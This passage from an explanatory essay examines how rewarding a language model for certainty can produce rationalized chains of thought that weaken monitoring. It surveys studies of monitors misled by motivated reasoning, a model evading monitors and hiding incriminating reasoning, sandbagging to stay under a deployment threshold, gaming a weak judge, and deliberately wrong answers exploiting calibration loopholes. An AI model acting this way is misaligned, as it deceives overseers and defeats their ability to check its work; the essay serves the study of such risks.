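The human safeguard may be weaker in a model rewarded for certainty. This is an inference from how people and models learn, and no direct comparison has tested it. In Byrnes's account, desire and prediction error train different parts of the brain, so a wish usually has to affect beliefs by directing attention. In a language model, the same weights determine both what it predicts and what it writes, and a certainty reward changes those weights directly. The model first learned from prediction errors on human text, but training on certainty alone gives it no new text or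 answers that could expose its mistakes, as a red arrow does for the man with the Bitcoin.

This fits He and colleagues' experiments with single problems, in which rewarding certainty usually just strengthened the model's existing preference. In the simple version of Rigoli's model, this means being right was worth nothing, so only the bonus counted. Training with an answer key also changes the shared weights, but it can push the trained model away from a wrong answer.

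The contrast with people is less sharp than this suggests. Alexander's theory assumes that the separation in the brain is incomplete, and a model keeps much of what it learned from text, especially if a penalty limits how much training can change it. A certainty reward also doesn't depend on whether an answer is comfortable. A model earns the same reward for being certain of 12 as for being equally certain of 15, so the effects should look less like wishful thinking than like the premature agreement that Simon and Read describe.

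Self-deception may be the wrong name for the result, since a self-deceiver has evidence against the false belief. If training changes a model so thoroughly that it predicts the wrong answer, it may no longer contain evidence against that answer. Its chain of thought could then report its reasoning faithfully and still be confidently wrong.

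## What a monitor can learn from a rationalized chain of thought

A monitor usually reads a chain of thought for signs that the model is hiding something, such as a plan it leaves out of its answer. A rationalized chain may hide nothing, because the model may have given too much weight to the reasons on one side, written those reasons down and chosen its answer because of them. In that case the chain is a faithful record of bad reasoning, and reading it more suspiciously would not reveal a second motive.

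In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) treat motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as separate problems, and a chain of thought can have either without the other.

A chain of thought can be faithful even if the model reached its conclusion before writing it. Someone who sees at once that 91 is 7 × 13 and then writes out the multiplication has given their real reason. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this kind of post-hoc reasoning by cutting a chain after each sentence and checking what the model would answer at that point. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining sentences are probably post-hoc, but they may still be faithful.

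*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) later found that models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought mostly on questions where they already had a strong belief, whereas unfaithfulness alone was more likely where their belief was weak. If certainty rewards strengthen a model's initial preferences, they might produce more reasoning that makes no difference to the answer without producing more false accounts of how the model reached it. This is an extrapolation from the paper's findings.

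### Arguing around an instruction

Howe and Carroll trained versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, to prefer one side of an everyday choice. Some choices were between a safe option with a middling outcome and a risky one that could turn out better or worse. Others were between a reward now and a larger one later. During training, each version received a reward of 1 for recommending the favoured option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The training reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

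After each of ten rounds of training, the researchers tested the models on about 60 new choices, adding to the prompt a list of principles that favoured the opposite of what training had rewarded. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to fit the rewarded option. In one case the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff, with the justification that "I may not even need it in a year".

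A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated each chain was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose over training. One of the researchers also rated 50 chains from a late round. The two ratings matched for 27 chains and were within one point of each other for 46.

Howe and Carroll then used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct as a monitor. They gave it the principles and the final answer, once with the chain of thought and once without, and asked whether the answer followed the principles. They counted the cases in which the monitor correctly rejected the answer without the chain but approved it with the chain. This number grew over training in every setting. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the chain misled it in only 0 to 2 of 60 cases, however long the training had lasted.

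The trained models broke the principles more often, so the number of cases where the chain misled the monitor could have grown even if the chains became no more persuasive. If the chain misled the monitor on one violation in five, 10 violations would produce 2 such cases and 50 would produce 10. The count also leaves out any cases where reading the chain corrected the monitor, so it doesn't show whether the chain did more harm than good.

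Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on a single model. Their main prompt also had the model give the answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which encourages rationalization. When they dropped that step, the models usually complied more, and motivated reasoning still tended to increase, but less smoothly. The rewards were external because they depended on which option the researchers chose to favour. The experiments therefore show how rationalization can affect a monitor, but not whether intrinsic rewards cause rationalization.

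The results also suggest a partial remedy. Because the small monitor judged these answers correctly until it read the reasoning, a developer could run it both with and without the chain of thought and send any disagreement to a stronger model. Every case that Howe and Carroll counted would produce such a disagreement. They doubt that small monitors can pass the right cases to larger ones, since a small monitor misled by the reasoning would have no grounds for passing the case on, but this objection doesn't apply if the monitor also judges the answer alone. The method would require more compute and might raise many false alarms. It would also fail when the answer alone doesn't reveal the problem.

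### After-the-fact reasons on ordinary questions

Models also justify answers after the fact when nobody has trained them to favour one side. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. Each model answered every question ten times.

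Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked the reverse, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%. Either chain might look reasonable to a monitor that never saw the other.

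The researchers flagged a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to say yes or no to that type of question. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning on 0.04%, or two pairs. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining data are ambiguous, so the lowest rates are hard to interpret.

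The test also can't prove that the conclusion came first, because changing a question's wording might change which facts a model recalls. But recall doesn't explain every case. In 18% of the flagged pairs, the typical model cited the same facts both times but reasoned from them differently. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly detect the leaning towards yes or no in a model's internal activity before it began to reason.

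With up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 2,623 of 9,668 questions at least once for lack of information. With up to 64,000 tokens, it did so on only 628. Its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly with the higher limit, and about 80% of those pairs included a question it had sometimes declined under the lower one. When the researchers read the chains, they found that the model had made up reasons for a yes or a no on some of these questions. An intrinsic reward didn't cause this either, but critics of such rewards fear the same pattern, in which a model invents support for an answer instead of saying "I don't know".

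A chain of thought can also describe a check that never happened. On a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning tried one example for $n=2$, which failed. It then ruled out every $n\ge 2$, citing a "careful examination of the constraints". The final answer was right, and a monitor that looked for signs of checking would have counted the claim in the model's favour.

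Arcuschin et al. conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A visible gap or contradiction is a reason to distrust an answer, but a smooth argument is only weak evidence that it is right. A reward that makes the text smoother could therefore remove some of the gaps and contradictions that a monitor relies on.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers generally found less unfaithfulness in models that reason at length. In newer measurements, monitors do well on some tasks, but the chains of thought of at least one newer model are less informative.

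### Which tokens the reward scores

The choice of tokens that a reward scores determines how directly training shapes the text a monitor reads. Let $r$ be the reward for an attempt and $a$ its final answer. The variation in reward among attempts at one question splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[r\mid a]\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid a)\big].$$

Variation across attempts has two parts, variation between attempts with different answers and variation among attempts with the same answer. Only the second part favours one way of reasoning over another when both lead to the same answer.

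| Reward | What it scores | Can chains with the same answer earn different rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Final answer | No |
| Majority voting | Final answer | No |
| Confidence in the answer tokens | Probabilities of the answer, given the chain | Yes, if one chain makes the answer more certain |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities throughout the output | Yes, through the wording of the chain itself |

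The four attempts in the earlier example had self-certainty scores of 24, 23, 21 and 20, the first two wrong and the last two right. If the two wrong attempts share an answer, the total variance in scores is 2.5, of which 0.25, or 10%, is among attempts that give the same answer. If all four attempts give the same answer, that share is 100%. So as training makes a model's attempts agree, a certainty reward increasingly rewards how the chain is written.

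The length of the reasoning adds to the effect. When a score is averaged over an output with 950 tokens of reasoning and 50 tokens of answer, the reasoning gets 95% of the weight. Raising the average by 0.1 would take a mean increase of about 0.105 per token in the reasoning or 2 per token in the answer.

A reward on the answer alone also changes the chain, but it doesn't directly score a confident derivation higher than a hesitant one. Rewarding confidence in the answer tokens affects the reasoning more directly, since the model can raise that confidence by arguing more one-sidedly. The reinforcement learning version of RLSF, the method from van Niekerk and colleagues, is more direct still, because its reward model learns to score complete solutions, including the reasoning.

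Leading developers try to avoid scoring the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes the company's policy against directly grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning. OpenAI is concerned that a model may learn to write misleading reasoning to satisfy the grader. Experiments in its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had shown that penalizing chains for their content can lead a model to hide its intent.

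Unlike a grader that checks for forbidden thoughts, a certainty reward gives a model no particular reason to leave one out unless the thought is hard to predict. The risk is that the model's style and how often it reconsiders will gradually change, not that it will hide a specific plan.

Developers have also broken the practice by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. According to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that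 it had exposed about 8% of chains to the reward function in an incident that affected Claude Mythos and two other models. These cases offer only limited reassurance about certainty rewards, which would score every chain at every update.

### An intrinsic reward that helped monitors

It would be wrong to conclude that any intrinsic reward on the chain harms monitoring. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, designed one to keep the chain informative about the output. Leaving out some scaling, the reward for attempt $i$ is

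$$\hat I_i=\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid q,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid q,z_k),$$

where $q$ is the question, $z_i$ is the attempt's chain of thought, $a_i$ is what the model produces after it, and the sum runs over the chains from all $G$ attempts. The first term rewards confidence, but the second subtracts whatever confidence the model would have had with its other chains. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and also 0.9 on average over all the chains, the reward is zero. If the average is 0.3, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

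Anwar et al. added this term to an external task reward. They tested it in programming and mathematics environments where models could earn reward without solving the problem properly. The term made the chains more useful to monitors, even when training also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor. Like a certainty reward, the term requires no labels and uses only the model's own probabilities.

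Still, a confident argument for a wrong answer can earn this reward in full if the other chains would have led to different answers. The researchers prove that a chain must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. They expect most failures with current models to come from the monitor's own judgment, for example when a misleading rationalization distracts it. If a chain argues for 12 and the model then answers 12, the monitor can predict the answer from the chain. To tell whether 12 is wrong, the monitor has to solve the problem itself or notice something suspicious in the text.

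### Informative without being faithful

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring argue that strict faithfulness is the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling a chain unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. That standard assumes that a model could write out everything it computes as a neat sequence of steps.

The research organization METR tested how much a monitor can learn from such chains in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. One clue was an email exchange about a brainteaser, and adding four to the brainteaser's solution gave the answer. A right answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues and estimated whether the model could work out each one without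 a chain of thought.

When a model needed its chain of thought to work out the clue, the chain nearly always showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. METR found three plausible exceptions among 21,272 such attempts. It also used OpenAI's o3 to build a detector that was given the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue. The detector correctly classified 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when clues were so simple that models often failed to mention them, it detected about 99% of the attempts that used one.

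These are strong results, but a monitor in ordinary use would look for rarer events. If 1% of chains involved the behaviour in question, only about one in five alarms from a detector with METR's error rates would be correct. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and its task made detection easier because a genuine solution to a hard problem takes a lot of visible work, so an answer without that work stands out. A choice between a safe and a risky investment can't be checked this way, because a few plausible sentences can support either side. Howe and Carroll acknowledge that their models didn't need a chain of thought to choose, so their experiment falls outside the conditions where METR found chains most faithful.

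The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, questions what the earlier tests measured. Because nobody knows exactly how a language model reaches a conclusion, researchers couldn't compare the chain with the real process, so they tested whether the answer depended on anything besides the text of the chain. For an easy question, the answer often should. Suppose someone takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you finish the sentence about which language people speak in Paris. If you say "French", you contradict the words forced on you, and by this test you are unfaithful.

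People also leave out many influences when they explain their decisions, and other methods of interpreting models have similar faults. But nostalgebraist argues that chains of thought have a practical advantage, because any result a model carries from one written step to the next has to pass through text that people can read. So it makes sense to start by assuming that a chain of thought is written in good faith.

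But nostalgebraist does expect unfaithful chains when training discourages a model from revealing its actual reasoning. A reward for certainty might do this whenever the actual reasoning is hesitant. If the training makes the model itself less hesitant, however, the chain stays faithful and the problem is overconfidence. The argument for reading chains in good faith is weaker for a model trained on its own certainty than in the ordinary case.

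### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability can fall even when developers try to keep graders away from the chain of thought. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. The company calls preserving monitorability a core goal but also sees a need for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading the chain.

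OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under ordinary, non-adversarial conditions too, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap came from shorter chains that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and it narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had already found that longer chains are easier to monitor. The certainty rewards in Jin and colleagues' main experiment sharply shortened outputs, so such rewards could weaken monitoring just by making chains shorter.

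Two of the tests are closer to rationalization. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This problem persisted with longer chains. But Astra cited the opinion in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a monitor that read the answer could learn what the chain had left out. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as normal programming practice. OpenAI considers this wording "consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning" and not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment.

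OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of chains of thought, and it is still investigating why the model gained more control over them. It doesn't attribute the change to certainty or agreement rewards, so Astra provides little evidence about the effects of those rewards. But the case does show that avoiding direct grading doesn't guarantee chains that monitors can use.

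### Where missing doubt would do the most damage

Some monitoring doesn't depend on a model admitting doubt. A monitor can check an equation or run a program no matter how confident the chain sounds. Without reading the reasoning, it can also often judge whether an answer breaks a clear rule, as Howe and Carroll's small monitor did.

Monitoring would suffer most on tasks where the monitor can't check the answer and relies on the model to flag its own uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and human experts have time to review 100. If the model expresses doubt about 60 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones, the experts can review those 100 and find 60 errors. If the model's doubts were unrelated to its errors, they would find only about 10, even though the model is just as accurate. Medical advice, legal research and forecasts are plausible examples of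 such tasks, because the truth may be hard to establish or may emerge only much later.

A monitor could also find it harder to tell honest mistakes from deliberate underperformance. OpenAI notes that actions alone often can't settle this, and that the chain of thought can help. If a model writes that it is unsure of a method and then gets the wrong result, the monitor has some reason to suspect an honest mistake. If training removes the remark, the monitor sees only confident reasoning and a wrong answer, which fit either explanation.

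A certainty reward directly raises token probabilities, which developers might check when the chain of thought no longer expresses doubt. In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, these probabilities were less informative after training with a certainty reward than after training with test cases. A more independent signal would have to come from outside that reward, such as a confession that the model writes after its answer and that developers reward separately.

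## Can a reward be built under which honest doubt pays?

Honest doubt can pay if the reward compares the confidence a model states with whether its answer was right. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950, is the squared error $(q-a)^2$. If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is

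$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The model can't change the second term by changing its report, and the first is zero only when $q=p$. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 60% and 0.40 when it states 100%. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the true chance, no report does better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

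The table compares this penalty with a certainty reward. The reward here is the negative entropy of a model that gives one answer the stated probability and the remaining probability to one other answer.

| Stated confidence | Average penalty if the true chance is 60% | Average penalty if the true chance is 90% | Certainty reward in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.67 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
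| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

The lowest penalty moves with the true chance, while the certainty reward is highest at 100% in both cases.

### Why the reward has to see the outcome

Suppose a reward pays $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. Its average is

$$E(q,p)=p\,f(q)+(1-p)\,g(q).$$

A reward that doesn't depend on the outcome must be the same whether the model is right or wrong, so $f=g$ and the average reward is $f(q)$, which doesn't depend on the true chance of being right. Any report that is best for a model that is right 90% of the time is therefore also best for one that is right 10% of the time, so the reward can't be strictly proper. A constant reward is proper in the weak sense, because it makes every report equally good, but it gives the model no reason to be honest.

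The same reasoning applies to self-certainty, which gives the same reward for a given text and set of probabilities whether the answer is right or wrong. Such a reward therefore can't teach a model how confident to be, though confidence may still help pick out good answers.

Agreement rewards can partly encourage honest doubt. *TTCL*, described earlier, rewards a model for being honest about how often its attempts agree, but not about how often they are right.

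### A right answer must be worth more than an admitted failure

A squared-error penalty used alone can favor deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence receives no penalty, while one that tries its best and honestly states 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding the ordinary reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

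$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right then earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns nothing. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, to give it a real reason for doubt. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and then a number.

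| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Answer key | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The answer-key model was right 63% of the time, its calibration error was 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results are what one would expect if it claimed 100% confidence on practically every question. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but its error on unfamiliar datasets was still about 0.21.

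Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards of this kind a model can game. For smooth $f$ and $g$, a reward is safe over the whole range of confidence, at least in the weak sense, exactly when

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\frac{g'(q)}{q}\le 0$$

and a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. The equation makes the honest report best, and the second condition removes the incentive to fail on purpose. RLCR passes, since both fractions equal −2. An outcome-blind reward has $f'=g'$, which satisfies the equation only if both are zero, so a constant is the only one that passes.

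Small changes can reopen the loophole. If the squared error counts double, an honest model's expected reward is $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever its chance of being correct is below 50%. The model then does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared error, the threshold is about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards to see whether it would find the loophole. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, by difficulty:

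| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative losses were largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the squared error hardly mattered on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. One reward that passes the test in theory still cut accuracy on easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

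Replying "Unknown" is honest in a narrow sense, but a model can be perfectly calibrated even if it has stopped trying to answer. A reward for honesty therefore also has to encourage the model to try.

### Teaching the number: DCPO, CalibSFT and CREDO

RLCR uses one reward to train both the model's reasoning and its stated confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as training aims when a model is overconfident, because rewarding right answers can also raise its confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

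The DCPO method trains accuracy and stated confidence separately. It trains the tokens of the reasoning and answer only on whether the answer was right, and the tokens of the stated confidence only on how close that confidence was to a target. The target combines the share of attempts at the question that were right with whether this particular attempt was right. Without the separation, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

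However, DCPO penalizes the absolute distance between stated confidence and the target, and Tan et al. point out that this isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a question. If the target gives equal weight to its two parts, it is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell these attempts apart, its average penalty is 0.20 for stating 80% and 0.24 for stating 60%, so it does better by overstating its confidence. A squared penalty would have made 60% the best report, because the average target is 0.6. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO produces calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, which their reward isn't.

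A sound reward can still fail if the model never outputs an honest confidence value. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that training pushes a model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already outputs it. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time and always give its confidence as either 95% or 60%. If it gives 60% once in a hundred attempts, the push towards 60% is about 25 times weaker than if it gave both values equally often. With eight attempts per question, it would give 60% at least once for only about 8% of questions.

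The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with a target like DCPO's. They select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model trains on low confidence as often as high. It learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. After CalibSFT, RLCR's calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086. On general reasoning, which the model had not trained on, the error fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but much of it remained.

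Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. In their method, CREDO, the model ends its output with one of two reserved tokens, H for high confidence and L for low. The program ignores which one the model picks and computes

$$c=\frac{\pi_\theta(H)}{\pi_\theta(H)+\pi_\theta(L)}.$$

This removes the randomness of sampling a number. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 90% in half its samples and 30% in the other half, its average report is correct, but its average squared error is 0.33 instead of the 0.24 it would get by always reporting 60%. Because $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can also adjust it directly by its squared error from a mixed target. Removing that adjustment raised the calibration error from 0.094 to 0.241 in one mathematics run. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome contradicts the model's confidence, which improved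 accuracy.

All three papers report results for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy and calibration error. The benchmarks differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Training | Ma and colleagues | *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 57.4%, 0.372 | 64.2%, 0.315 | 70.6%, 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.139 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 68.2%, 0.159 |
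| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.128 | 64.7%, 0.122 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | – | 67.2%, 0.086 | – |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | – | 64.8%, 0.104 | – |
| CREDO | – | – | 75.2%, 0.103 |

RLCR lowered the error in every column. DCPO did very well in two columns, but in Fan and colleagues' test its error was slightly higher than with the answer key alone. CalibSFT and CREDO have the best figures, though each method's figures come from its own inventors. On programming problems, CREDO reached 60.0% accuracy with an error of 0.064, compared with 57.6% and 0.153 for DCPO.

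### A calibrated number beside a rationalized argument

These methods show that training can greatly reduce the overconfidence that results from grading against an answer key. But they calibrate a number stated after the reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Suppose two chains of thought both end in the answer 12 with 60% confidence. One reports the derivation that produced the answer, and the other is a justification for a guess. RLCR gives them the same reward because its formula uses only the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct. DCPO and CREDO also don't check whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer.

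The written analysis of uncertainty doesn't solve this. CREDO rewards the analysis based on how close the confidence stated after it is to the target, so a list of invented worries could earn full reward if it led to the right number. When Fan et al. removed the analysis, calibration error barely changed, from 0.094 to 0.096, while accuracy fell from 75.3% to 70.9%. The analysis seems to help the model solve problems, but in this single run good calibration didn't depend on it.

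A calibrated number is still useful to a monitor with limited time, who can send the least certain answers to an expert. CREDO's number is especially convenient because it took 372 distinct values in mathematics, compared with 15 to 22 for the trained models that wrote a number, so a developer can set a threshold much more finely. But the number doesn't show which step is doubtful, and the chain above it may contain no expression of doubt.

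### Confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding models for honesty about their own conduct. After a model answers, it is told to write a confession listing what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did it, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A second model judges the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn this reward. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance. The model then earns more on average by cheating. But if it cheated, it can explain how, and a judge can easily check the explanation. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, a true confession earns more on average as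 long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

The researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose and eventually approached 100%. In one example, the model admitted that it had labelled its sentences without meeting the required lengths.

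A newer version of the training generally improved confessions in tests of other kinds of misconduct. Models that had misbehaved more often reported the behaviour as a failure instead of saying they were unsure whether it had happened. Expressing less doubt was more honest here, since the misconduct had occurred. The training changed little when models had behaved well.

The main exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Confessions did worse on this test after training. In most of the failures the researchers inspected, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't give its motive, which was to stay under the limit. A rationalized chain of thought also gets the motive wrong.

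Confessions showed a related weakness when Barak and colleagues gave them to monitors meant to detect the influence of a hint or a bias. Monitors given the confession often did worse than those given the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The researchers note that these tests suit confessions poorly, because being influenced isn't always misconduct. They also warn that a confession's fixed structure may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

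### Can a model confess an error it does not recognize?

Barak et al. found that the model confessed honestly less often when it had failed through confusion than when it had misbehaved intentionally. That fits the earlier distinction between lying and confabulation, since a model that confabulates has no true account to give.

To write the confession, the model still has to check its answer again against each requirement, which may expose a miscounted sentence or a missed condition. The model also has access to the internal activity behind its original answer, which Barak and colleagues think may help. They have not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own work than on another model's.

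Access to that activity helps only if the activity contains some sign of the error, and training on certainty may have removed that sign. The judge has no answer key, so if it makes the same mistake as the model, it will reward the model for claiming success.

A confidence score trained on outcomes can indicate likely errors even when the model can't identify the particular mistake. If the model has been wrong on four in ten questions of a certain kind, the squared-error penalty trains it to state about 60% confidence on the next one, even when it detects no error in its steps. This is an advantage over a confession, which is better suited to misconduct that the model can identify.

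### Partial repairs to intrinsic rewards

A developer without enough answer keys may still want to use intrinsic rewards. The developer could score only the answer, as RLSF and majority voting do, so that a hesitant sentence in the reasoning doesn't by itself lower the score. Both methods have raised accuracy, but RLSF's effect on calibration was mixed and majority voting eventually collapsed in most long runs. Scoring only the answer therefore removes a direct pressure on the wording but doesn't supply the missing information about whether the answer is correct. A stricter version, based on DCPO, would keep the confidence score from training the reasoning tokens at all. Ma and colleagues showed that this kind of separation helps when an answer key trains the reasoning. Without a key, the reasoning would need some other source of reward.

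Another fix is to stop training early, since certainty rewards often raise accuracy for a few dozen updates before they lower it. In *No Free Lunch*, however, Qwen3-1.7B was already using fewer transitional words before its accuracy fell, so stopping when accuracy peaked would have preserved only part of its expressed doubt. A developer also needs some questions with known answers to see when accuracy peaks.

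Those questions could contribute to the reward as well. Suppose a share $m$ of the training questions have answer keys and use the squared-error penalty, while the others pay $k$ times the stated confidence. If the model can't tell which questions are which, the best report is

$$q^*=p+\frac{(1-m)\,k}{2m},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. Take a model with a 60% chance of being right and set $k=1$. If 90% of the questions have keys, it should state about 66%. Once fewer than about 56% have keys, it should always state 100%. With $k=0$, the honest report is best however few keys there are, provided there are some. A few outside checks can therefore support honest confidence if the developer pays nothing for confidence elsewhere, but a certainty reward on the remaining questions can easily overwhelm them. If the model can recognize the checked questions, it may learn to be honest only on those.

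Researchers have tested mixtures mainly for their effect on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues got better mathematics scores from one pass with self-certainty followed by one with an answer key than from two passes with the key, but averaging the two signals throughout training did no better than the key alone. In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, switching to test cases after 50 steps of self-certainty gave almost the same accuracy as training with test cases alone, while switching after 105 steps left accuracy lower. Neither result shows whether the outside checks restored doubt about wrong answers. An ordinary answer key doesn't reward such doubt, so a developer who wants it back would have more reason to switch to a reward like RLCR's.
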